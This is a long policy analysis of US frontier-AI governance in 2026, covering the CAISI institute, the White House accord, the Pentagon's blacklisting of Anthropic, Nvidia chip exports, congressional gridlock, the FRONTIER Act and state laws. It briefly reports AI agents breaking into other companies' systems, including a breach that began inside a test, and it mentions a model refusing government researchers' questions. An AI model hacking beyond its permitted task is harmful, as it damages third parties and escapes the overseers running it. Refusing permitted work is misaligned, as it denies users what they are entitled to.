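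The officials most willing to become experts are those with strong views about policy. In a polarised country, a new president from the other party will trust these officials least. If the president removes them or ignores their advice, their successors have less reason to learn the job.

CAISI fits the model only partly. Its staff need influence, and in 2026 they seem to have had little. But contrary to the model's assumption, knowing how to test frontier AI is worth a great deal outside government. The government can therefore hire people who already have the skill, as it did with Burns and Christiano, instead of waiting for officials to acquire it. That outside demand also makes them expensive to keep. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in July that companies pay such people far more, and that he wanted them to come for "tours of duty". Short tours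 might fill vacancies, but they leave little time to learn what only government can teach, such as how to work with the intelligence agencies.

Elections seem to drive out some senior officials. In *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the US Federal Government* (2021), Alexander Bolton, John de Figueiredo and David Lewis used personnel records covering millions of federal employees from 1988 to 2011. They found that senior career officials were more likely to leave after presidential elections, especially at the start of a president's term and in agencies whose outlook differed from the new president's. They also found tentative signs that some executives one level down stayed in the hope of being promoted into the vacancies. The records span only three changes of party in the White House, so the findings could partly reflect the particular circumstances of those three.

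*Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (2023), another large study, found less turnover but a different kind of harm. Jörg Spenkuch, Edoardo Teso and Guo Xu matched personnel records from 1997 to 2019 to voter registrations. Political appointees came and went with their party, but the civil service as a whole did not. They then compared the same procurement officers under presidents of their own party and of the other one. When an officer's party was out of power, cost overruns on her contracts were about 8 percent higher than the average overrun. These officers stayed in their jobs but seem to have worked less well, perhaps because their morale was lower.

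The two studies can both be right, since the first finds its effect among senior officials and the second covers the whole civil service. Neither measures small technical teams like CAISI, where losing five people could end a line of research.

In *Democratic Backsliding, Populism, and Public Administration* (2020), Michael Bauer and Stefan Becker argue that populist governments treat bureaucracies differently depending on what they want from the state and how well officials can resist. Some capture an agency for their own use instead of shrinking the state, while others dismantle or sabotage it. Their usual methods are to centralise decisions, redirect money, replace staff with loyalists, change the norms of the service and reduce its accountability to outsiders.

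Several of these have parallels at CAISI. The White House removed a director, brought the staff closer to it and restricted what they published. But it didn't cut CAISI's budget, and Kratsios told Congress the agency could use more money. If this is populism, it looks more like capturing the agency than destroying it. Other presidents have done similar things. Terry Moe argued in *The Politicized Presidency* (1985) that modern presidents of both parties have good reasons to centralise decisions in the White House and appoint people they trust. So the treatment of CAISI as a whole is weak evidence of populism, and the removal of Burns is somewhat stronger evidence.

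### How companies discount a rule

A company deciding whether to comply with a rule has to guess how long the rule will last. Suppose a safety measure costs the company 10 and the penalty for lacking it is 15. If the rule is certain to survive, the company saves money by complying. If the rule survives with probability q, the expected penalty is 15q, so the company invests only if q is above two thirds. At q = 0.5, for example, the expected penalty is 7.5, so the company does not invest.

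Polarisation affects the result by lowering q. Suppose the opposition has an even chance of winning the next election and, if it wins, would revoke the rule with probability r, so q = 1 − 0.5r. If the opposition only mildly objects to the rule and r is 0.4, q is 0.8. If it would certainly revoke the rule, q falls to 0.5. The company complies only in the first case, even though the election is equally close in both. In the second, the government would need a penalty above 20 to get the company to adopt the measure.

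Small yearly risks also add up. If a rule has a 90 percent chance of surviving each year and the company would face the penalty only after four years, then q = 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, which is slightly too low for the company to invest.

There is little direct evidence that AI companies reason this way. OpenAI and Anthropic kept working with the institute after Trump revoked Biden's order, and three more companies voluntarily signed agreements. But giving government testers access to a model is less of a burden than delaying a launch, and it earns goodwill from an administration that can restrict a company's sales. Their cooperation doesn't show that they would pay for an expensive measure required by a rule they expected not to last.

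Uncertainty can make companies too cautious. On 3 August 2026 five Democratic senators complained to the administration about its "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" to restricting models. They noted that OpenAI had limited access to GPT-5.6 after talking to officials, and worried that American companies were "overcorrecting" because they couldn't tell what the government would accept. The senators wanted Congress to put the process into law. A company that fears a sudden ban may do more than a clear rule would require, but it may focus on whatever worries officials at the time rather than on the most serious risks.

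The best reply to the discounting argument is that companies also answer to governments and businesses that a US president doesn't control. California and the European Union have their own rules for frontier developers. An insurer can charge a careless company more for cover, and a bank may refuse to buy a model without evidence that it is secure. Suppose these pressures add 3 to the safety measure's benefit to the company, whatever the federal government does. At q = 0.5 the total benefit is then 7.5 + 3 = 10.5, so the company invests after all.

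This reply works less well for measures that protect people who are neither customers nor shareholders. A bank will pay for protection against a model that leaks its customers' data, but it has much less reason to pay for safeguards against a stranger using the same model to make a weapon. Discounting therefore does most harm to measures that protect outsiders. Insurers could provide some of the missing incentive if they had to cover such harm, but they would need reliable test results to set prices, and the government has published only a few of CAISI's 40-odd evaluations.

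## Bargains between leaders and AI companies

A president can influence AI companies without issuing any rules. He decides whether a chipmaker may sell to China and whether the military may buy from a company, and he can call a company's board. Executives therefore have good reason to agree when he asks them for a promise.

Suppose a government wants outside auditors to check frontier models. Under a general rule, an agency publishes the requirement, every developer above some threshold has to meet it, and a company that objects to how officials apply it can go to court. If the president instead negotiates a bargain with a few chief executives, it doesn't bind the companies he didn't invite. If a company that agreed to it breaks its promise, he decides whether to react, and he may be gentler with a friend than with a critic.

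The contrast is rarely this sharp. Regulators also choose which cases to pursue, and a president who punishes a company usually has to use a legal power that a judge can review. The two differ in how much the outcome depends on one person's opinion of the company.

### Why populists and technology companies might agree

Piergiuseppe Fortunato, an economist at the UN Conference on Trade and Development, argues in Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (2026) that populists and large technology companies both benefit from weak institutions. Training advanced models takes so much money, energy and computing power that a few companies control the technology, and their decisions about design, price and access start to work like public rules. Populist leaders complain that regulators, independent courts and international bodies stop them from acting decisively. The companies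 often dislike the same institutions because they slow expansion or limit the use of data. If a populist weakens a regulator for his own reasons, the companies gain even if the two sides don't like each other or coordinate.

Fortunato mentions American proposals to weaken independent agencies and antitrust enforcement but doesn't examine any closely. His argument also treats regulators and courts as the same sort of obstacle. A company may be glad to see a regulator lose power over it, but it needs independent courts to protect it if the leader turns against it. Companies are therefore likely to support a populist's deregulation and resist his attempts to gain personal control over them.

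### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of the one-page text, in which each company promises to:

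- monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and make sure they don't hack into other systems
- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check them too
- appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it doesn't name a common auditor or a testing method. Each company can therefore pick its own auditor and decide what to show it. The auditors report to the company's board, and none of the four promises includes publishing the findings.

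Several executives, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon, attended the meeting but didn't sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft already has a testing agreement with CAISI, so the missing signature may not mean much. But a general rule would have covered Microsoft whether or not Nadella signed.

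The signatories and the White House disagreed about what they had achieved. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. The accord's text fits Amodei's view slightly better, since it says that turning the promises into law "may make sense" later.

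The accord probably strengthened oversight slightly. A company that had no outside evaluator has now publicly promised to get one, and its employees and investors can ask whether it has kept that promise. But nobody outside the companies can tell whether the audits are serious.

All of this can be explained without populism. Biden also collected voluntary promises from AI companies, and The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) announced another. The main difference is that he also had a mandatory reporting rule. Safety incidents explain the timing of the accord, which followed a summer in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other companies' systems.

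### A task force and an investigation

Five days after the accord, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* also lists as members Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. According to Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*, the group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and has 120 days to report. If that period began with the announcement, the report is due around 1 February 2027.

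The force, which is not a regulator, will look at how companies and agencies report AI breaches and hacks, and at how the government could use its existing powers to respond better, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). This could be useful, since the United States has no general federal duty to report AI incidents. But its members have other interests in the companies. Kupor used to be a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which helped fund Leading the Future. Michael's department is fighting Anthropic in court, and Ferguson's agency is investigating several AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI.

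An FTC official confirmed that investigation on 30 September, the day after the accord, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, so it was not a response to the accord.

The FTC inquiry could strengthen oversight the most of all these measures. The FTC can demand internal documents, which might include the incident records that the accord leaves with company boards. It also enforces a law against deceptive business practices, and in privacy cases it has long treated a company's broken public promise as deception. It could try the same argument against a company that promised an outside audit and never arranged one, which would give the accord some legal force.

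Whether it does so depends largely on Ferguson. Congress designed the FTC to be independent of the president, but Trump fired its two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, and Ferguson now also belongs to a task force that reports to him. No published FTC rule specifies which safety failures by developers break the law. The companies under investigation therefore don't know what the FTC will punish, or whether a good relationship with the White House would help them. There is no public evidence so far that the inquiry has favoured anyone, and an ordinary consumer protection agency might well have opened it under another president.

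### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US military began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. In early 2026 the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to let it use the model for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

On 27 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly ordered his department to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and he made the formal decision on 3 March. The label lets the government exclude a company from defence contracts because its products might expose the military to threats such as spying or sabotage. The department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. It also required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United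 States Department of War*. Trump separately banned Anthropic's products across the government.

The Pentagon's supporters argue that a supplier shouldn't decide how the country fights. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objects to a company becoming part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can't remove Amodei the way they can remove a president who misuses a weapon. People who aren't populists could make this argument too, since it doesn't depend on the claim that Trump alone speaks for the people.

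Anthropic replies that AI isn't yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The company also says the label has cost it billions of dollars in business.

Thayer's argument supports ending the contract better than it supports blacklisting the company. The government could answer that a contractor's software might also fail during an operation if it relied on Claude. That would justify barring military contractors from using Claude, but not Trump's ban at civilian agencies.

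Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic challenged him in two courts, and they reached opposite results.

| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Date of ruling | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law | A defence procurement statute (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Does the law require bad intent by the company? | Yes | No |
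| Did the government retaliate for Anthropic's speech? | Yes | No |
| Result | Anthropic won | The Pentagon won, 2–1 |

Whether the 2018 law requires malicious intent depends partly on its wording. It covers the risk that someone may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function to it, extract data from it "or otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that all of these imply malice. The court's majority in Washington disagreed and held that the Pentagon needed only a reasonable concern about the product. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), two pieces of evidence satisfied the judges. Claude had turned down questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had described a possible military operation as a breach of its terms of use.

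Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, another law firm, finds this evidence weak in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic had since fixed the refusals, and the government had dropped its claim that the company could alter the military's version of Claude after delivery.

The finding on retaliation matters more for populism, because ordinary deregulation wouldn't explain retaliation. Judge Rita Lin in California pointed out that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after calling it dangerous. She wrote that national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics" (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). An appeals court majority in Washington concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company supported AI regulation (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon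 supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026).

The order of events favours Lin's reading. Hegseth announced the result four days before he made the formal finding. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief in which 17 former national security officials called this "conclusion first and justification later". It is also hard to explain why the ban covered the whole government if the fear was that Claude would fail in battle. But there was a real disagreement over the contract, and most defence ministries would dislike a supplier that reserved the right to say no. The evidence of punishment is therefore stronger in how the administration retaliated than in the original quarrel.

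The judges split even though Republican presidents had appointed all three. Trump had appointed the two in the majority. The dissenter, Karen LeCraft Henderson, called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and in November the government opposed the request. Rehearings are rare, but Morse (2026) expects one here because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

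If the ruling stands, it will probably weaken oversight. A company that limits how customers may use its model now risks losing military business, and the former officials warn that other developers will hesitate to adopt safeguards. Anthropic could afford to refuse, but a start-up with one large government contract probably couldn't. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

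The dispute also supports a narrower version of Fortunato's argument. Four technology trade associations filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did employees of OpenAI and Google. Thayer's institute filed the only brief supporting the government. The industry wanted a court to restrain the administration, even though much of it also wanted fewer rules for itself.

Musk's access to the Pentagon contrasts with Anthropic's. On 30 September, five days after the ruling against Anthropic, Hegseth set up a panel on future military technology called Project Meridian and named Musk, whose xAI competes with Anthropic, as one of its leaders. Three watchdog groups sued over its closed meetings. In November a judge described the panel as "entirely opaque and closed to the public" and ordered its members to keep their records, according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon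 Panel 'Entirely Opaque'*. Musk's appointment is only weak evidence that loyalty earns access, because he also runs SpaceX, a major military supplier, and had quarrelled publicly with Trump.

### Nvidia's chips and its chief executive

When Trump let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, he announced that the government would take 25 percent of the revenue. Supporters, including Huang, argue that such sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and take business from Huawei, Nvidia's Chinese competitor. Critics reply that the chips would help China train frontier models and equip its military.

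The Commerce Department's approval of buyers turned out to be less reassuring than it should have been. In November the New York Times found that the department had cleared about two dozen Chinese companies to buy H200s or assemble servers with them, including some with ties to suppliers of China's military. Licensing records reported by Lau and colleagues then showed that by 11 May the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. The Pentagon now lists both as Chinese military companies. None of the chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since stopped H200 shipments to China, so the approvals may not have added much to China's computing power.

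Huang resigned on 12 November after admitting an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company. American officials suspected her of being a Chinese intelligence asset. On 17 November Nvidia's board said it did not intend to bring him back. Trump and Vice President JD Vance then pressed the directors, who reinstated him by 23 November.

A president could have had an ordinary reason to intervene, since Nvidia had lost roughly $1 trillion in market value within days of the resignation. But company lobbying explains Trump's intervention less well than it explains the H200 decision, because he sided with Huang against a board that had wanted Huang gone. This fits Weyland's account of personal rule better than it fits any ideology about the people and the elite. Nvidia also needs export licences from Trump's government, so its directors had reason to listen even if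 nobody threatened them.

Trump's intervention also makes the accord look weaker. The accord relies on independent board committees to make sure companies fix safety problems. Nvidia's board gave in to the president within a week, less than two months after the company signed the accord. Huang returned to run the company after the board opened an investigation into whether a foreign intelligence service had targeted him.

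Discretion over chip controls first weakened oversight and then allowed a quick correction. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule aimed at a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in data centres abroad. A week later it added Megaspeed to its Entity List, which restricts what American companies can sell to listed foreign firms. Both steps came only after the newspaper reports, although Commerce agents had investigated Megaspeed for months in 2025.

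### The case for and against discretion

The best argument for bargains is speed. Trump had six signatures eleven weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, while Congress had passed no law on frontier safety. When officials worried about Anthropic's models in mid-2026, they got the company to suspend foreigners' access without waiting for a bill. A president can also use export licences and contracts to get promises that no agency has the power to demand. If an incident reveals a new danger, he can change the terms at once, whereas a statute with a fixed computing threshold may stay out of date for years.

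An unpublished standard leaves companies unable to plan for it and voters unable to check whether companies have met it. Appeals are also difficult. Anthropic could sue because Hegseth had used two statutes, and it still lost most of a year. A company that merely stops being invited to the White House has nothing to challenge in court.

Discretion also gives companies a reason to spend money on the leader instead of on safety. Take again a safety measure that costs 10, with a penalty of 15 for lacking it. Suppose the president decides whether to impose the penalty, and courting him costs 3 and cuts the chance of a penalty to 20 percent. Courting him and skipping the measure then costs 3 + 0.2 × 15 = 6 on average, which is 4 less than the cost of the measure.

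Companies lobby regulators too, but an agency with published rules and many officials is harder to win over than a single leader. Companies also adjust to whoever holds power. After the midterms, for example, Nvidia looked for lobbyists with ties to the Democrats.

These advantages are greatest in the first weeks after an incident, before anyone has had time to write a rule. After that the case for discretion weakens, because the government has had time to publish a standard and companies have had time to learn what pleases the president.

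### Chip restrictions in the defence bill

Congress can take a decision away from the president by writing it into law, and in November 2026 members of both parties tried to do this for chip exports. They chose the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill, because Congress passes one every year and can attach other measures to it. One proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving it remote access to them, so a president could no longer allow such sales as a favour to a chief executive.

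Polarisation didn't stop this effort. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released the licensing records that embarrassed his own party's administration. House leaders of both parties backed the restrictions. Lau and colleagues write that Huang's reinstatement added momentum.

As of 1 December, though, the restrictions were not law. Lawmakers were still circulating different versions of the text, and Huang was due to testify to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. Trump could veto the bill. He vetoed an earlier defence bill in December 2020, after losing an election, and Congress overrode him with votes from both parties.

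Chips are an easy subject for this kind of cooperation because both parties fear China and a law can define a restricted chip by its technical performance. An adequate safety audit is harder to define, and the parties have no foreign rival to unite them on it. But the Cato Institute sees room for them to agree on limits to surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon and Anthropic failed to settle these limits in a contract, and a law would settle them publicly.

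## Deadlock in Congress and lawmaking by the states

Congress has passed no law on the safety of frontier models, although members of both parties have written bills. Most voters in both parties want stricter rules, so polarisation, the usual explanation, doesn't obviously explain why their representatives can't agree on any.

### The gridlock interval

The political scientist Keith Krehbiel explained in *Pivotal Politics* (1998) how Congress can fail to act even when most of its members want to. His model, which doesn't depend on party loyalty, places every possible policy on a single line. Each legislator has a favourite point on that line and prefers policies closer to it.

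Most laws need more than a simple majority in Congress. In the Senate, 41 of the 100 senators can block a bill by refusing to end debate, a tactic known as the filibuster. If the president vetoes a bill, Congress needs two thirds of the votes in each chamber to override the veto. Whether a bill becomes law therefore depends on the "pivotal" legislators whose votes complete these larger majorities.

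Suppose the line runs from 0 (no AI rules) to 10 (very strict rules), and we rank the senators from least strict to strictest. Supporters of a stricter law need 60 votes to end debate, so they must win over the 41st senator. If the president vetoes the law, they need 67 votes to override the veto, so they must also win over the 34th. Opponents of strict rules also need 60 votes to loosen them, so they must win over the 60th senator. Say the 34th senator's favourite point is 3, the 41st's is 4, the 51st's is 7 and the 60th's is 8, and the president wants fewer rules than any of them.

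If the existing rules are at 3.5, most senators want to tighten them to about 7. But the president vetoes any stricter bill, and the 34th senator, who already finds 3.5 slightly too strict, votes to uphold the veto. Rules at 7.5 would be equally hard to loosen. Congress can't change rules anywhere between 3 and 8, and this range is called the gridlock interval. If the rules were at 2, the 34th senator would prefer anything between 2 and 4 to the existing rules, so Congress could pass a bill just short of 4 over a veto, though most senators would still want much stricter rules.

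Polarisation widens the interval by moving the 34th and 60th senators further apart. Where the parties' views on a subject overlap, the interval is narrow and Congress should be able to act.

### Votes in the new Congress

From January 2027 the Democrats will have 56 senators, so they will need four Republicans to end debate and 11 to override a veto. They will also have at least 259 of the 435 House seats, enough to pass a bill there alone. Overriding a veto in the House takes 290 votes if every member votes, so they would need up to 31 more votes. Republicans who wanted to loosen federal AI rules would need 16 Democratic senators to end debate.

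Some AI bills look capable of winning the votes of four Republican senators. Josh Hawley has written a bill with the Democrat Chris Murphy that would make the operators and developers of AI agents liable for hacking incidents, according to Crowell & Moring. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would speed up federal permits and protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres. Winning eleven Republican votes would be much harder, since each senator would be openly voting against Trump.

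Trump might not veto a safety law. The accord he signed in September left room for legislation, and he might accept audits in return for limits on state laws. If he signed one, the Democrats would need only the 41st senator's support. In the example, that senator would accept rules up to 4.5, so even a law that Trump signed would be modest.

Representative Jay Obernolte of California, who leads House Republicans' work on AI legislation, has reached the same practical conclusion as Krehbiel. He said that "to do anything substantive, we need 60 votes in the Senate", according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte*.

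### What the model leaves out

Legislators can try to pass AI provisions by attaching them to bills that Congress considers too important to let fail. A senator may accept an AI provision she dislikes if the alternative is no defence bill. Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025) describes how Trump and the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, tried to use the defence bill in November 2025 to stop states from regulating AI. They failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The chip restrictions proposed a year later have a better chance because both parties' House leaders support them.

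Shocks can also change what legislators want. If a serious incident moved the 34th senator's favourite point from 3 to 5, Congress could override a veto and move the rules from 3.5 to almost 6.5. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) sees a remarkable change in how Trump's officials talked about AI after Anthropic announced Mythos in April.

But a shock doesn't guarantee that Congress will pass a law, or that the law will address what happened. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Homeland Security Department order the shutdown of powerful AI systems. Four months later, the bill was still in committee. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that it covers only systems offered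 to third parties and incidents outside structured testing. It might not have covered the July breach, which began inside a test of a model that OpenAI had not released.

The most serious omission for AI is that Krehbiel's model places members of Congress along only one line. A member may want strict federal audits and also want to stop the states from writing their own rules. Another may oppose both. These differences give members something to trade, but they also divide each party. The political scientists Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins argue that majority leaders usually block floor votes on bills that would split their own party. If they are right, a bill can have enough support to pass and never reach a vote.

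### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is the most developed attempt at such a trade. Obernolte introduced it on 23 July 2026 with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republicans and three Democrats as the bill's original sponsors, and by November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties.

It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that the two released in June. In explaining it, they wrote that AI policy "can only be built to last if it's written by both parties", as quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

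The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, divides developers into three tiers. Companies in a higher tier also have all the duties of the tiers below.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
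| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an outside auditor every year |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development over three years | Hire a licensed organisation for continuous assessment, with a report at least every six months |

The yearly auditor checks whether a company has followed its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass. The licensed organisation continuously assesses whether the framework and the company's precautions are good enough. It requires that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. Two honest assessors could easily disagree about whether a model meets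 this standard, because they must weigh a small chance of disaster against benefits nobody has measured.

Critical incidents include theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and loss of control over a model. There is no general exception for internal tests, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face breach.

The bill would also let the commerce secretary stop a company from developing, releasing or internally using a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. In urgent cases the secretary could issue a provisional order without warning. It would last up to 45 days, and the company could demand a hearing where the secretary would have to justify it. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful offenders could go to prison for up to ten years.

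Under the bill, no other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on these grounds in any other way. Officials could no longer just cite imminent catastrophe and press a company to withdraw a model, as they may have done with Anthropic's in mid-2026. They would have to give written reasons and notify Congress within three days. The bill would limit political discretion but not remove it, because officials could still cite some other reason and the commerce secretary works for the president.

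### Ceiling or floor

The bill's supporters disagree about preemption. The June draft would have blocked, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Preemption in the FRONTIER Act as introduced is narrower but has no time limit. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for outside audits, incident reporting and disclosures about catastrophic risk. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and set rules for their own agencies.

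The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the clause's targets, so the word "new" does not seem to exempt laws that states have already passed.

In return, state attorneys general could receive incident reports and sue under the federal law for penalties of up to $1 million a day. But if the US attorney general sued over the same violation, the state's case would have to wait. A Democratic state could therefore lose control of a case to a Republican administration that wanted to be lenient with the company.

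Some people who liked much of the June draft objected to its preemption of state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calling preemption a "generational mistake". Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought its preemption would make it do more harm than good. The co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI, including Lieu, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026).

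On 19 November, after the Democrats had won the House, Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act with floor preemption, which displaces only state laws weaker than the federal one. For example, if the federal law required incident reports within 72 hours, it would displace a state rule that allows 15 days but not one that requires a report within 24 hours. The bill as introduced would displace both.

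Lau and colleagues report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Obernolte's office had presented the bill as a way to avoid a patchwork of state regulations. Under a federal floor, developers would face new federal duties and still have to follow stricter state laws. Courts would have to decide what counts as stricter. A state might require faster reports but on fewer kinds of incident, and it isn't obvious which law would protect people more.

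A floor could appeal to some Republicans as well as Democrats. Several leading Republicans opposed a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, and a floor would suit members who want both federal rules and state powers. But the four Republican senators Trahan needs may include some who support the bill only because it frees companies from state laws.

Congress has little time in any case. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the June draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees as a single bill. Its drafters split it up, and eleven of the resulting bills cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined package in December. Bills that don't pass before the new Congress starts in January lapse and have to be reintroduced.

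### Committees and a new caucus

A single committee for AI could avoid this delay. In October Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker in January, declined to rule out a special AI panel in the House. According to Lau and colleagues, Semafor reported in November that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee with the House, but on 1 December the Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader instead of Van Hollen. Schumer has not said what he thinks of the idea.

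This dispute is among Democrats, so polarisation doesn't explain it. Committee leaders of any party dislike losing control over a subject that attracts this much attention.

More than two dozen House members have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, led by the Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and the Republican Nathaniel Moran. Its members want to help write AI bills and to advise Congress quickly when an AI system fails. Caucuses can't summon witnesses or send a bill to the floor, but their members can negotiate a compromise on a bill before a committee takes it up. This one suggests that bipartisan cooperation on AI safety survived a bitter election, though its members make up about 6 percent of the House.

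### Laws in three Democratic states

States passed AI laws while Congress argued. Most states have no equivalent of the Senate's 60-vote rule, and in many a single party controls both chambers and the governorship. Krehbiel's gridlock interval is much narrower in those states, but it doesn't disappear, because governors can still disagree with their own party. In 2024, California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a frontier AI bill written by Democratic state senator Scott Wiener. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a less strict bill that Wiener also wrote. Wiener will join Congress in January.

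New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, also a Democrat, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Illinois legislators passed SB 315 in 2026, shortly before Trahan and Obernolte released their draft, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Illinois also has a Democratic governor and legislature.

The California and New York laws closely resemble each other and HB 286, a Utah Republican's bill that failed in 2026.

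| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Utah, HB 286 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Annual revenue for the heaviest duties | Above $500 million | Above $500 million | At least $500 million |
| Main duty | Publish and follow a safety framework | Publish and follow a safety framework | Publish a safety plan and, for some chatbots, a child protection plan |
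| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Main sponsor's party | Democratic | Democratic | Republican |
| Governor's party | Democratic | Democratic | Republican |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Died in the state senate |

Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026) gives the start date for New York. California also requires a report within 24 hours if an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury.

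The states have passed laws where Congress has not, and those laws have influenced the federal proposals. Hendrix cites analysts at DLA Piper who found that the June draft's frontier rules appear to draw on the laws of California, New York and Illinois. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline matches New York's.

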